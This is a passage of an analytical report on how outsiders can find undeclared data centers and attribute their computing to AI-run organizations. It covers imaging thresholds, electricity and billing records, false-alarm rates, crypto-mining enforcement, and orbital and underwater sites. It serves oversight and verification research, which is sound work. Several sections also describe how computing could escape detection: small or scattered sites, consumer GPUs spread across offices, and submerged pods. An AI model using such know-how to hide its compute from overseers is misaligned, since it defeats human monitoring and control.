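Digital work tends to become visible when it depends on a particular location, very short delays or very large amounts of computing. Andon Market needs a shopfront because it relies on walk-in customers. Fast traders need towers because they compete over milliseconds. Companies that train the largest models need sites with cooling equipment and substations that are easy to see from above.

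Most of the cases here depended on none of these. Sumner could have rented his computer in almost any region. Even the persuasion experiments, in which AI replied almost instantly, did not require servers nearby, because a signal can cross the Atlantic through fiber in about 30 milliseconds, a delay nobody waiting for a text message would notice.

The rule predicts whether outsiders can find the infrastructure, not whether they can identify its user, who may only be renting it.

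Some activities would have to grow enormously before size alone made them visible. An organization would have to run about 2,000 projects the size of the Bun port at the same time to reach 50 megawatts, roughly the size of the smallest site that public image analysis handles well. To use that much power, a persuasion campaign would need about 18 billion conversations a month, more than two for every person on Earth.

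## Finding an unknown site and identifying its user

Most of the methods described so far apply to sites that observers already know about. An investigator may also have to find an undeclared data center, one whose existence or purpose nobody has reported to those entitled to know. In either case, the investigator may then need to identify whose work runs there. Confirming a known site is the easiest of these tasks, finding an unknown one is harder, and identifying the user is the hardest. A method that does one of them well can fail completely at the next.

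### Confirming a declared site

Confirming a declared site is the easiest task because the claim tells observers where to look and what should be there. If Larkfield declares a 15-megawatt building that has been running since October, observers can use a good photograph to check the address and the cooling equipment, and a thermal image to check whether that equipment is warm.

SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes such a check at a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, where a 50-megawatt unit was reported to start in October 2025. SynMax flew a thermal drone over the unit in March 2026. Cooling equipment covered the roof, but all of it was cold, and the company concluded that the unit had no power yet. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and a cold roof can't rule out a few racks under test. But the heat from 50 megawatts of servers would have had to leave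 the building somewhere, so the images are good evidence that the unit wasn't fully operating.

Even an easy check can fail if the address is wrong. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi and colleagues warn that a listed address may belong to another building on the same campus. An observer who photographed an office block by mistake could accuse an honest operator of having no servers.

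### Searching without an address

Knowing a data center's address makes it much easier to study by satellite, as the Ajman data center shows. Fenced yards and storage units were visible there five months before the announcement, but they look significant only to someone who knows what came later. The Federation of American Scientists, which studied those images, considers optical satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

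One set of high-resolution images of the contiguous United States would cost about $120 million at $15 per square kilometer, the low end of the Federation's price range, and new construction would make them out of date within months. Analysts therefore usually start from public reports, but Epoch AI acknowledges that this approach misses data centers that no news report, rumor or database mentions.

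Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask how small a site can be before each search method stops working. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100, less than the 1.5 kilowatts used earlier. The table combines their findings on equipment with the data center counts they take from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Power | Typical cooling equipment | Share of US commercial buildings with similar equipment | Data centers worldwide above this power |
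|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Cooling towers: 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m², 43% of larger ones | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% | Between the other two counts |
| 0.1 MW | Units like ordinary air conditioners | Packaged air conditioners: 43% | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A 10-megawatt site stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for its building. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, and AI servers using that much power fit into roughly 2,000 square meters. An ordinary building of that size rarely needs a tower. But the United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, nearly all of them below 18,500 square meters, and about 3 percent of these smaller buildings, or 175,000, have one. Searchers would therefore have to rely on the size and position of the equipment.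 Koopmanschap and Barten expect an AI site to have tall arrays on the ground, whereas some commercial buildings have smaller units on the roof.

A 1-megawatt facility has chillers that look like those of a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket. A 100-kilowatt facility fits in a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

Electricity records can also help find data centers, because their load stays high and flat at night, when most commercial buildings use much less power. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads, so there are more candidates than data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The data center counts are also probably too low, because Pilz and Heim lacked information on many company-owned and Chinese sites. Their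 range for sites above 10 megawatts is only a 70 percent interval, and construction since 2023 has made it out of date.

These limits matter for AI-run organizations because a site below them can still run a useful number of agents. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need only about 4.5 megawatts by the earlier estimate, so a company running that many in its own building could be one of several thousand candidates.

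The methods also require different kinds of access. Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission, but aircraft need access to the airspace, and searching electricity records requires the utility's cooperation. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, but only near a site that investigators already suspect. Undersea sites, which Teague and colleagues examine, raise separate detection problems.

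### Which conclusions rest on tests

The 10-megawatt limit has some experimental support. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognizing data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might have worked at 5. The perfect score above 10 megawatts also means little without the number of sites tested. If there were 20, for example, a program that detects about 86 percent of such sites would still have a 5 percent chance of recognizing them all.

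Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit depends on a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. They give no false-alarm rate for the program, which would matter a lot in a search of a whole country. They conclude that outsiders can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 to 100 megawatts, if the owner is trying to avoid discovery. They haven't tested this case and say the uncertainty is large.

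Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about searching for buildings. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and think this is too little to make power use a good way of finding secret sites. They would rather track chips from the factory, since few factories make them. Their argument assumes that a well-resourced state is breaking a treaty. They think monitoring data centers may be enough when a government regulates companies at home. An AI-run firm is usually closer to this easier case, because a national regulator can demand the utility's records and send an inspector.

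*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a "less robust" supplement to six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Half of these layers depend largely on the people who work with AI. Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblower programs work depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. An AI-run organization might need very few human accomplices, which would leave investigators more dependent on the technical layers, which Baker and colleagues consider unready.

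| Conclusion | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images reveal sites above about 10 MW | Koopmanschap and Barten | One test of a recognition program, plus knowledge of cooling equipment |
| Sites of 1 MW or less resemble ordinary buildings | Koopmanschap and Barten | Building statistics and manufacturers' designs; the test included three sites near or below this size |
| Tracking chips is more reliable than searching for sites | Scher and Thiergart | Judgement, supported by power estimates |
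| Satellite images should supplement other methods | Baker and colleagues | Published research and 18 expert interviews; no field trial |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends combining methods, since none is foolproof and the strengths of one can offset the weaknesses of another. A combination helps less if its methods are wrong in the same cases.

### The false-alarm problem

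A test can flag nearly every undeclared site and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 buildings, only one of which is the site they want. Their test has a sensitivity of 95 percent, meaning it flags 95 percent of true sites, and it wrongly flags 5 percent of other buildings. These rates are invented for the example.

expected correct flags = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

expected false flags = 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50

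chance that a flagged building is the right one = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 50) ≈ 2%

The test is still useful because it has cut 1,000 buildings to about 51, which an inspector could visit in a few weeks. But a 2 percent chance would not justify publicly accusing any of their owners.

If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would leave about 0.90 correct flags and 2.5 false ones. A building flagged by both tests would then have a 27 percent chance of being the right one. The next table repeats the calculation for the ends of the two ranges from Pilz and Heim.

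| Candidates | After one test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 335 | 5% | 52% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 1,325 | 1% | 21% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 41% |
| 30,000 | 0.06% | 1% | 19% |

Each extra test also gives investigators another chance to miss the site they want. The probability that three tests all flag it is 86 percent, so investigators would miss it about one time in seven.

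Independent tests are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and electricity records as independent, because a site that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. This holds for some buildings, but a cold store has both large cooling equipment and a steady electricity load, so both tests could easily flag it by mistake. If the second test also flagged half of the buildings wrongly flagged by the first, 25 false alarms would remain, and the chance that a building flagged by both was flagged correctly would be about 3 percent instead of 27.

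The calculation also assumes that the undeclared site exists. If investigators thought the chance of that was only one in five, a building that failed both independent tests would have about a 7 percent chance of being the site. A tip, a missing shipment or an unexplained electricity account may help more than a slightly better image, because it reduces the number of candidates before testing starts.

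### What the search for cryptocurrency miners showed

Illegal cryptocurrency mining is the closest natural experiment. Miners fill buildings with machines that run day and night and give off heat, and where mining is illegal, they have reason not to report these machines. Unlike observers of AI, observers of bitcoin can also use public data to estimate the network's total hash rate, the number of guesses that all its machines make per second.

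China ordered bitcoin miners to close in May and June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 44 percent in May to zero in July. The total hash rate fell by 38 percent in June, which means much of the shutdown was real. But by the same estimates, China's share was back to about 22 percent in September and was 21 percent the following January.

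That September share was about 30 million trillion guesses per second. If the machines used 50 joules per trillion guesses, a plausible average at the time, they drew:

30 million × 50 joules per second = 1.5 gigawatts

Nobody could build that much capacity in a month, so a good part of it had probably kept running, or stood ready to restart, while the estimates showed zero. The Cambridge researchers inferred location from the internet addresses of miners who connected to cooperating mining pools, which combine many miners' computing and share the rewards. Those addresses do not always match the machines' locations, so neither the zero nor the 22 percent is exact. Even an exact national total would not have shown where any building was.

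Network records led to much smaller operations. In late 2021, regulators in Jiangsu province reported 4,502 internet addresses involved in illegal cryptocurrency mining, which together used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That is 10.8 megawatts in total but an average of only 2.4 kilowatts per address, about as much as an electric kettle. About a fifth of the addresses reportedly belonged to public bodies. A satellite could not have distinguished these machines from other equipment inside a university.

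Elsewhere, utilities often found miners because the miners were stealing electricity. A utility can compare the energy it sends down a local line with the energy it bills:

missing energy = energy sent − energy billed − normal losses

If a power line carries an average of 3 megawatts, and customers' meters account for 2.6 and normal losses for 0.15, then 250 kilowatts are unaccounted for. Inspectors can then check the buildings on that line. Malaysia's main utility, Tenaga Nasional, has installed meters at local substations for this purpose and keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises. The energy ministry said in 2025 that cryptocurrency miners at 13,827 premises had cost the utility about 4.6 billion ringgit, or $1.1 billion, since 2020. At 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that is about 10 terawatt-hours, or an average of 200 megawatts. If all the premises had run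 for the whole period, each would have drawn about 15 kilowatts, which is what a hundred AI agents would use at ten per chip.

Heat has also led investigators to cryptocurrency miners, sometimes by accident. In May 2021, police in Sandwell, a borough in the English West Midlands, raided an industrial unit they believed was a cannabis farm. They had reports of people visiting at odd hours, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. They instead found about 100 bitcoin machines, which at 1.5 to 3 kilowatts each would have drawn 150 to 300 kilowatts.

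That July, Ukraine's security service announced that it had found an illegal cryptocurrency farm in Vinnytsia with about 3,800 game consoles. Ukrainian journalists later reported that the consoles had been used to play a football video game to earn virtual currency, so investigators had apparently misidentified the work even though they were at the site.

These cases support the use of electricity and network records, but they are a poor guide to an AI-run firm that pays its bills. If Larkfield used 250 kilowatts and paid for them, its consumption would not show up as unbilled energy. Its machines would not need to contact a mining pool either. For AI, the closest equivalent to bitcoin's public total is the estimate of chips sold, which is far less precise. The published cases also include only miners who were found, so they can't show what share went undetected.

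### Who uses the computers

Identifying a site's user means tracing a chain of organizations. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Crusoe developed the buildings, Oracle provides the cloud service and OpenAI uses the computing. An observer can find the site from a photograph and may find the developer from a permit, but neither source identifies the customer.

Even a site's owner can be hard to identify at first. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that projects often operate under opaque holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC, for as long as possible. As construction proceeds, permits and news reports often reveal the owner, but the user may remain unknown even after the building opens. For Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI names Google as the owner of the chips but lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". If analysts have to guess which part of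 Google uses a Google building, they would probably find an outside tenant even harder to identify.

Epoch AI sometimes can't tell what portion of a site a customer uses, either. The portion matters because 2 percent of a gigawatt site is 20 megawatts, more than many whole data centers have. A cloud company could also move half of its chips from one customer to another overnight without changing how the cooling towers look.

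Records that can establish each link do exist, but outsiders can rarely see them.

| What investigators need to know | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site | Deed and company register | Public offices in many countries |
| Who occupies the building | Lease and electricity account | Landlord and utility |
| Whose chips are in which racks | Hosting contract and equipment inventory | Building operator |
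| Who rents the chips, and how many | Cloud contract and billing log | Cloud company |
| Who pays | Bank transfers and invoices | Banks and both parties |

A lease is most useful when one tenant has a whole building or a separate hall. If several customers share the same machines, the cloud company's billing log is the best evidence. It normally records which account used each type of chip, for how long and in which region, though it may not name the building. The average number of chips in use is:

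average chips = chip-hours billed ÷ hours in the month

Suppose Larkfield's log shows that it used 122,000 chip-hours in a 730-hour month. That is an average of 167 chips, which would draw about 250 kilowatts at 1.5 kilowatts each. Nobody could get that figure from measurements taken outside the data center.

Payments are less precise evidence because prices vary. If Larkfield pays the cloud company $366,000 a month and chips rent for between $2 and $4 an hour, it could be using about 125 to 250 chips. But a bank can supply payment records without the cloud company's help, and those records would also show payments to a provider that Larkfield had not mentioned. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum proposal, suggests adapting banks' money-laundering checks to track important points in the AI supply chain. Nobody has tested the idea. The proposal mentions a tool that the author's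 acquaintances in Ukraine built to search government purchases and estimate the country's computing capacity. Many governments publish their purchase records, and these might be enough to identify an AI-run public agency's supplier.

A billing account may name a reseller or a subsidiary, so the cloud company also has to know who is behind the account. Banks already have to make similar checks on their customers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements. Six include satellite surveillance, but only two would require computing providers to verify their customers' identities. Five include reports on the use of computing, and two include financial intelligence.

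Physical measurements can still help test whether a customer list is complete. Suppose a cloud company's records for one building show that customers used an average of 20,000 chips, which should need about 30 megawatts. If the utility's meter shows 50 megawatts, 20 are unexplained. The company may be using that power itself, the chips may be less efficient than investigators assumed, or the records may omit a customer. Investigators cannot tell which from the meter reading, but a regulator can ask the company to account for the 20 megawatts.

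## Forecasts of how much will remain visible

A forecast of how visible AI-run organizations will be depends on what the forecaster counts. One definition of the visible share is:

visible share = amount in activities that outsiders can detect and attribute ÷ total amount

The amount could be revenue, decisions, electricity or possible harm. Suppose Larkfield still rents its servers in a shared data center, so outsiders can detect and attribute only its warehouse. The figures are invented.

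| | Trading | Accounting software | Bicycle parts | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million | 10% |
| Decisions a day | 900,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Electricity | 50 kW | 250 kW | 100 kW | 25% |
| Largest plausible loss to others | $500 million | $450 million | $50 million | 5% |

Outsiders can see almost none of Larkfield's decisions but a quarter of its electricity use. If Larkfield moved its servers into its own building, outsiders could see all of its electricity use but would still know nothing about its trades.

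Electricity is also the only row that outsiders could fill in with instruments. The revenue and decision figures come from the firm's own records, and the harm figures are guesses about events that haven't happened. Most available forecasts concern electricity, the measure that physical observation captures best.

### Growth in activity and gains in efficiency

An organization's computing footprint, meaning the power its computing uses, can shrink while its work expands:

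growth in computing footprint = growth in activity ÷ gain in efficiency

Activity here means the number of tasks of a fixed difficulty, and efficiency gain means the factor by which the energy per task falls.

If activity grows tenfold in a year while the energy per task falls threefold, power use grows by a factor of 3.3. After three such years, it is 37 times as high. Larkfield's coding agents, which draw 250 kilowatts, would then need 9.3 megawatts, close to the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect a data center to stand out from ordinary buildings.

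If activity stays constant and efficiency improves at the same rate, the footprint falls by a factor of 27 in three years. The power needed to run a million agents, at ten per chip, would drop from 150 megawatts to 5.6, and image analysts could easily miss a site that small.

Differences in the yearly rates compound quickly. The next table shows what an operation that uses 1 megawatt today would use after three years.

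| Growth in activity per year | Efficiency gain of 1.4 per year | Gain of 3 | Gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 kW | 37 kW | 1 kW |
| Threefold | 9.8 MW | 1 MW | 27 kW |
| Tenfold | 360 MW | 37 MW | 1 MW |

### How fast efficiency is improving

Published estimates of the efficiency gain vary even more than those columns, largely because they measure different things. Some concern the use of finished models. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) estimates how fast the energy used per AI task has been falling. Google has reported the change in energy used by the median Gemini text prompt between May 2024 and May 2025, and Epoch AI has tracked the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score.

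*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how fast better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance. More efficient chips help with both training and running models.

| Source | Measure | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | Use: energy per task | At least 10 |
| Google | Use: energy per median prompt | 33 |
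| Epoch AI | Use: price of a fixed benchmark score | 9 to 900 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training: computing for fixed performance | 2.8 (range 1.8 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI | Both: operations per watt of leading chips | 1.4 |

Multiplying these figures together would count some gains twice, since energy per task already reflects better chips. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins, so a 900-fold drop in price does not imply a 900-fold drop in energy. Google's median could have fallen partly because users sent easier prompts.

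An AI-run organization mostly uses finished models, so the estimates for use are more relevant, but those estimates mainly cover short, simple tasks. The IEA notes that reasoning, video and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. No comparable trend appears to have been published for agents doing the same job year after year, so the threefold gain in the two examples is only a cautious guess.

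Worldwide, growth in AI activity has so far outpaced gains in energy efficiency. Electricity use in AI-focused data centers rose by 50 percent in 2025. If the energy per task fell tenfold over the same period, activity must have grown about 15-fold. The major providers reported only three times as many users, so each user would have generated about five times as much work, which is plausible given the spread of agents. This check is rough because the electricity figure also includes training.

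### Larger sites with their own power plants

The IEA expects data centers to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling. Its November 2026 outlook puts the 2030 figure at 1,000 terawatt-hours, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is an average draw of 114 gigawatts. In both projections, shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment hold back construction.

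Much of the growth is at sites that are easy to see. The agency used satellite images to track 93 large AI data centers, whose estimated capacity grew tenfold in the two years to September 2026, reaching 17 gigawatts. They should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete. The average site would grow from about 180 megawatts to 540 megawatts, far above the 50 to 100 megawatts at which public image analysis starts to work well.

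Even so, these sites hold only a minority of the world's capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) gives the agency's total for all data centers as 120 gigawatts today, with another 120 expected by the end of the decade. The 93 sites would therefore grow from 14 percent of capacity to about 21 percent. Large sites' true share will be higher because developers will start others, but much computing will remain in buildings that nobody tracks individually.

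On-site power plants make a data center more conspicuous by adding turbines, exhaust and a gas pipeline. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power takes 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the site's demand, so a 100-megawatt data center would need 130 to 170 megawatts of generators. The agency expects data centers to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

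Announcements are a poor guide to how much will be built. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, reports that developers had proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity but were building only 5.6. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found from satellite images that about a fifth of American on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* later reported plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to American data centers, which may include plants that would also supply the grid. Developers have also signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Any reactors that are built would be hard to overlook.

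The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027. A site of a given power can therefore fit into a smaller building, but its cooling equipment still has to remove the same amount of heat. Cooling capacity will remain a good basis for estimating a site's power as floor area becomes a worse one.

An AI data center's load can also swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. A utility could use these swings to distinguish AI training from a cold store or a smelter. Operators are installing batteries to smooth the load, which would hide the swings from the utility, but satellites can see the rows of battery containers.

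None of this growth makes a tenant easier to identify. If Larkfield moved its agents from a 50-megawatt data center to a 540-megawatt one, the building would be more visible, but Larkfield's share of it would shrink from 0.5% to less than 0.05%.

### Smaller models and scattered sites

An organization might not need a data center. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. A top gaming card draws up to 575 watts. A firm that put 100 of them in rented offices, two to an office, would add just over a kilowatt to each office's power use, too little to seem unusual to a landlord.

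Memory limits this approach. An agent with a long context can fill much of a consumer card's memory, so each card might serve only one or two agents at a time. The firm would be harder to see, but it would lose the savings that come from handling many requests together and would use more electricity in total.

Training is harder to spread across sites, but it has been done with small models. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 14 servers at a time, located on three continents. At 12 kilowatts each, 14 servers draw about 170 kilowatts. Leading models need thousands of times more computing, so this is weak evidence that anyone could train one the same way.

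Local politics could push in the same direction. Voters in ten American states backed restrictions on data center development in November 2026, as Saxena (2026) reports in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*. Developers might respond by building smaller sites that attract less opposition, or large ones in other states.

### Scenarios of rapid industrial growth

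Some researchers expect AI to expand physical industry enough to completely change what outsiders can see. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work humans can do at a competitive cost. He argues that AGI could also operate robots, and that robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

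To estimate how fast an economy of such machines could grow, Binder used 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would be of little use without more workers. If factories could also make the workers, nearly all output could go into building more capacity. Binder used John von Neumann's method to calculate the maximum growth rate of such an economy and found that physical output could double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen this to somewhat under two years. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

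The start would be slower because so few robots exist. In his model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while yearly robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions, several times the number of industrial robots now in use.

*The industrial explosion*, an essay on the same subject, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which the essay estimates could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. The second stage is robot factories that can copy themselves about once a year, and the third is machines built at a very small scale.

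To an outside observer, the first stage would look like an ordinary boom, with more trucks, more construction and more employees' cars, since Binder expects factories to hire people while it lasts. The cars would disappear in the second stage, but quadrupling electricity generation in six years would require so many new power plants, mines and factories that nobody could conceal the expansion as a whole.

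The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035. This differs greatly from Binder's forecast because the IEA models gradual productivity gains, task by task, mostly in office work, whereas Binder assumes that machines can replace workers everywhere.

Binder acknowledges that current systems are not close to AGI, so his calculation describes what could follow from AGI, not whether or when it will arrive. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the analysis shows such growth is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine counterarguments and similarly concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence is unwarranted. Regulation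 and physical bottlenecks were among the main uncertainties.

Binder's replies to such doubts are uneven. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take just over four years, and he simply expects someone to have automated the remaining tasks by then. On regulation, he reasonably argues that competition between countries would make a permanent ban unstable, but years of delay would be enough to make a forecast for the next decade wrong.

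A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that solar power limits how fast factories can copy themselves, because making panels takes energy. The limit is easy to calculate:

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time ÷ share of energy spent on making panels

If a solar panel takes a year to return the energy used to make it, and a third of all energy goes into new panels, the economy doubles in about 25 months. This agrees with Binder's estimate of closer to two years without fossil fuels. Even if the objection is right, the economy still grows, but about half as fast.

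### Data centers in orbit

Orbital computing currently consists of small experiments. According to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* (2026), the startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and trained a small model on it. Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite in October 2026 with four of its own chips, which can run for about 15 minutes before they have to shut down and cool.

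The plans are much larger. In November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission licensed SpaceX to operate up to one million data center satellites with an average of 175 kilowatts of computing each, as Live Trading News reports in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026). The full fleet's 175 gigawatts would be about three times the average draw of all the world's data centers in 2025. But SpaceX has until 2033 to launch the first satellite and until 2035 to launch a tenth of the fleet. Nvidia and SpaceX plan to launch a 500-kilogram computer in 2027, according to UNN's *Nvidia and SpaceX are preparing to send a supercomputer into space* (2026).

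A working data center in orbit would be hard to hide, because satellites can lose heat only by radiation, as Naser, Tariq and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence*. Saxena says each megawatt requires about 13,000 square feet, or 1,200 square meters, of radiator. By the radiation formula used earlier for roofs, that implies a two-sided panel at about 27°C. A 175-kilowatt satellite would need about 210 square meters of radiator, nearly the area of a tennis court, and even larger solar panels. Another startup, Cowboy Space, plans 1-megawatt satellites measuring 132 by 73 meters. Its rocket has yet to fly and its constellation has no licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cowboy Space unveils Big Iron orbital AI data center rocket* (2026).

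Radar and telescopes routinely track much smaller objects, and companies already sell photographs of satellites taken from other satellites. The area of a satellite's solar panels would set an upper limit on its computing, as cooling equipment does on the ground. Infrared measurements might also show how heavily the computers were being used, because a satellite has no wind or evaporation to carry heat away and must radiate nearly all the power it uses, along with the sunlight it absorbs. Nobody appears to have published a test of this use of infrared.

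The customers would be no easier to identify than in a shared building. At 150 watts per agent, one SpaceX satellite could run about 1,200 agents for any number of clients. The satellites would communicate mainly by laser, so outsiders would have no broad radio signal to pick up. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers*, consider orbit poorly suited to training large models from scratch, because it would require uploading enormous amounts of data. Running a trained model requires one large upload and then mostly text, so orbit suits agents better. But computing still costs far more in orbit than on the ground, so an AI-run firm would have little reason to pay for it soon.

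### Data centers under water

Underwater data centers already do commercial work, but they use much less power than the large sites on land. Teague and colleagues describe two commercial modules off Hainan in China, each with about 400 servers. The 2.3-megawatt Shanghai facility began operating in May 2026 and should eventually reach 24 megawatts, but it is not fully submerged. Microsoft ended its Natick project in 2024. Teague and colleagues could not independently confirm that the American company Subsea Cloud has any working sites.

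Heat is a poor way to find such a site, because moving water dilutes it:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width × mixing depth)

Teague and colleagues apply this to a 200-megawatt cluster 100 meters wide. If the heat mixes through 10 meters of water, a current of only 0.17 meters per second keeps the warming to 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. A 5-megawatt cluster 30 meters wide would warm the same current by about 0.02°C. The sharpest commercial thermal satellite does not help much, because it lacks the pair of infrared channels that scientists use to measure sea temperature accurately. A 150-megawatt cluster in the still water of a lake could warm the surface more, by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

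Sound travels farther. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, and Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up a very large cluster from roughly 5 to 20 kilometers away. By the same method, a single 2-megawatt pod would be detectable from between 160 meters and 3 kilometers away. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so investigators would probably need sonar images of the seabed to identify the source.

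Construction is much easier to observe. Teague and colleagues point out that only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can install large power cables. Most broadcast their positions by AIS, and radar can find those that stop broadcasting. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and satellites can monitor those yards. Once the pods are on the seabed, neither optical nor radar satellites can detect them.

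They also expect repair ships to reveal a large cluster. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour, and many of the repairs have to be done by hand.

This argument is much weaker for an organization that only runs agents. If one server fails, its agents can move to another and the rest keep working. Fewer than 1 percent of the 864 servers in Microsoft's second Natick capsule failed in two years, but they contained none of the AI chips that fail so often in training. At ten agents per chip, a 2-megawatt pod could run about 13,000 agents, and its owner might leave it alone for years. The pod would also need a thinner cable, which more ships could lay.

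Hiding servers at sea is expensive, though. Teague and colleagues think a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be more practical, because technicians can walk in and the servers can arrive in ordinary trucks.
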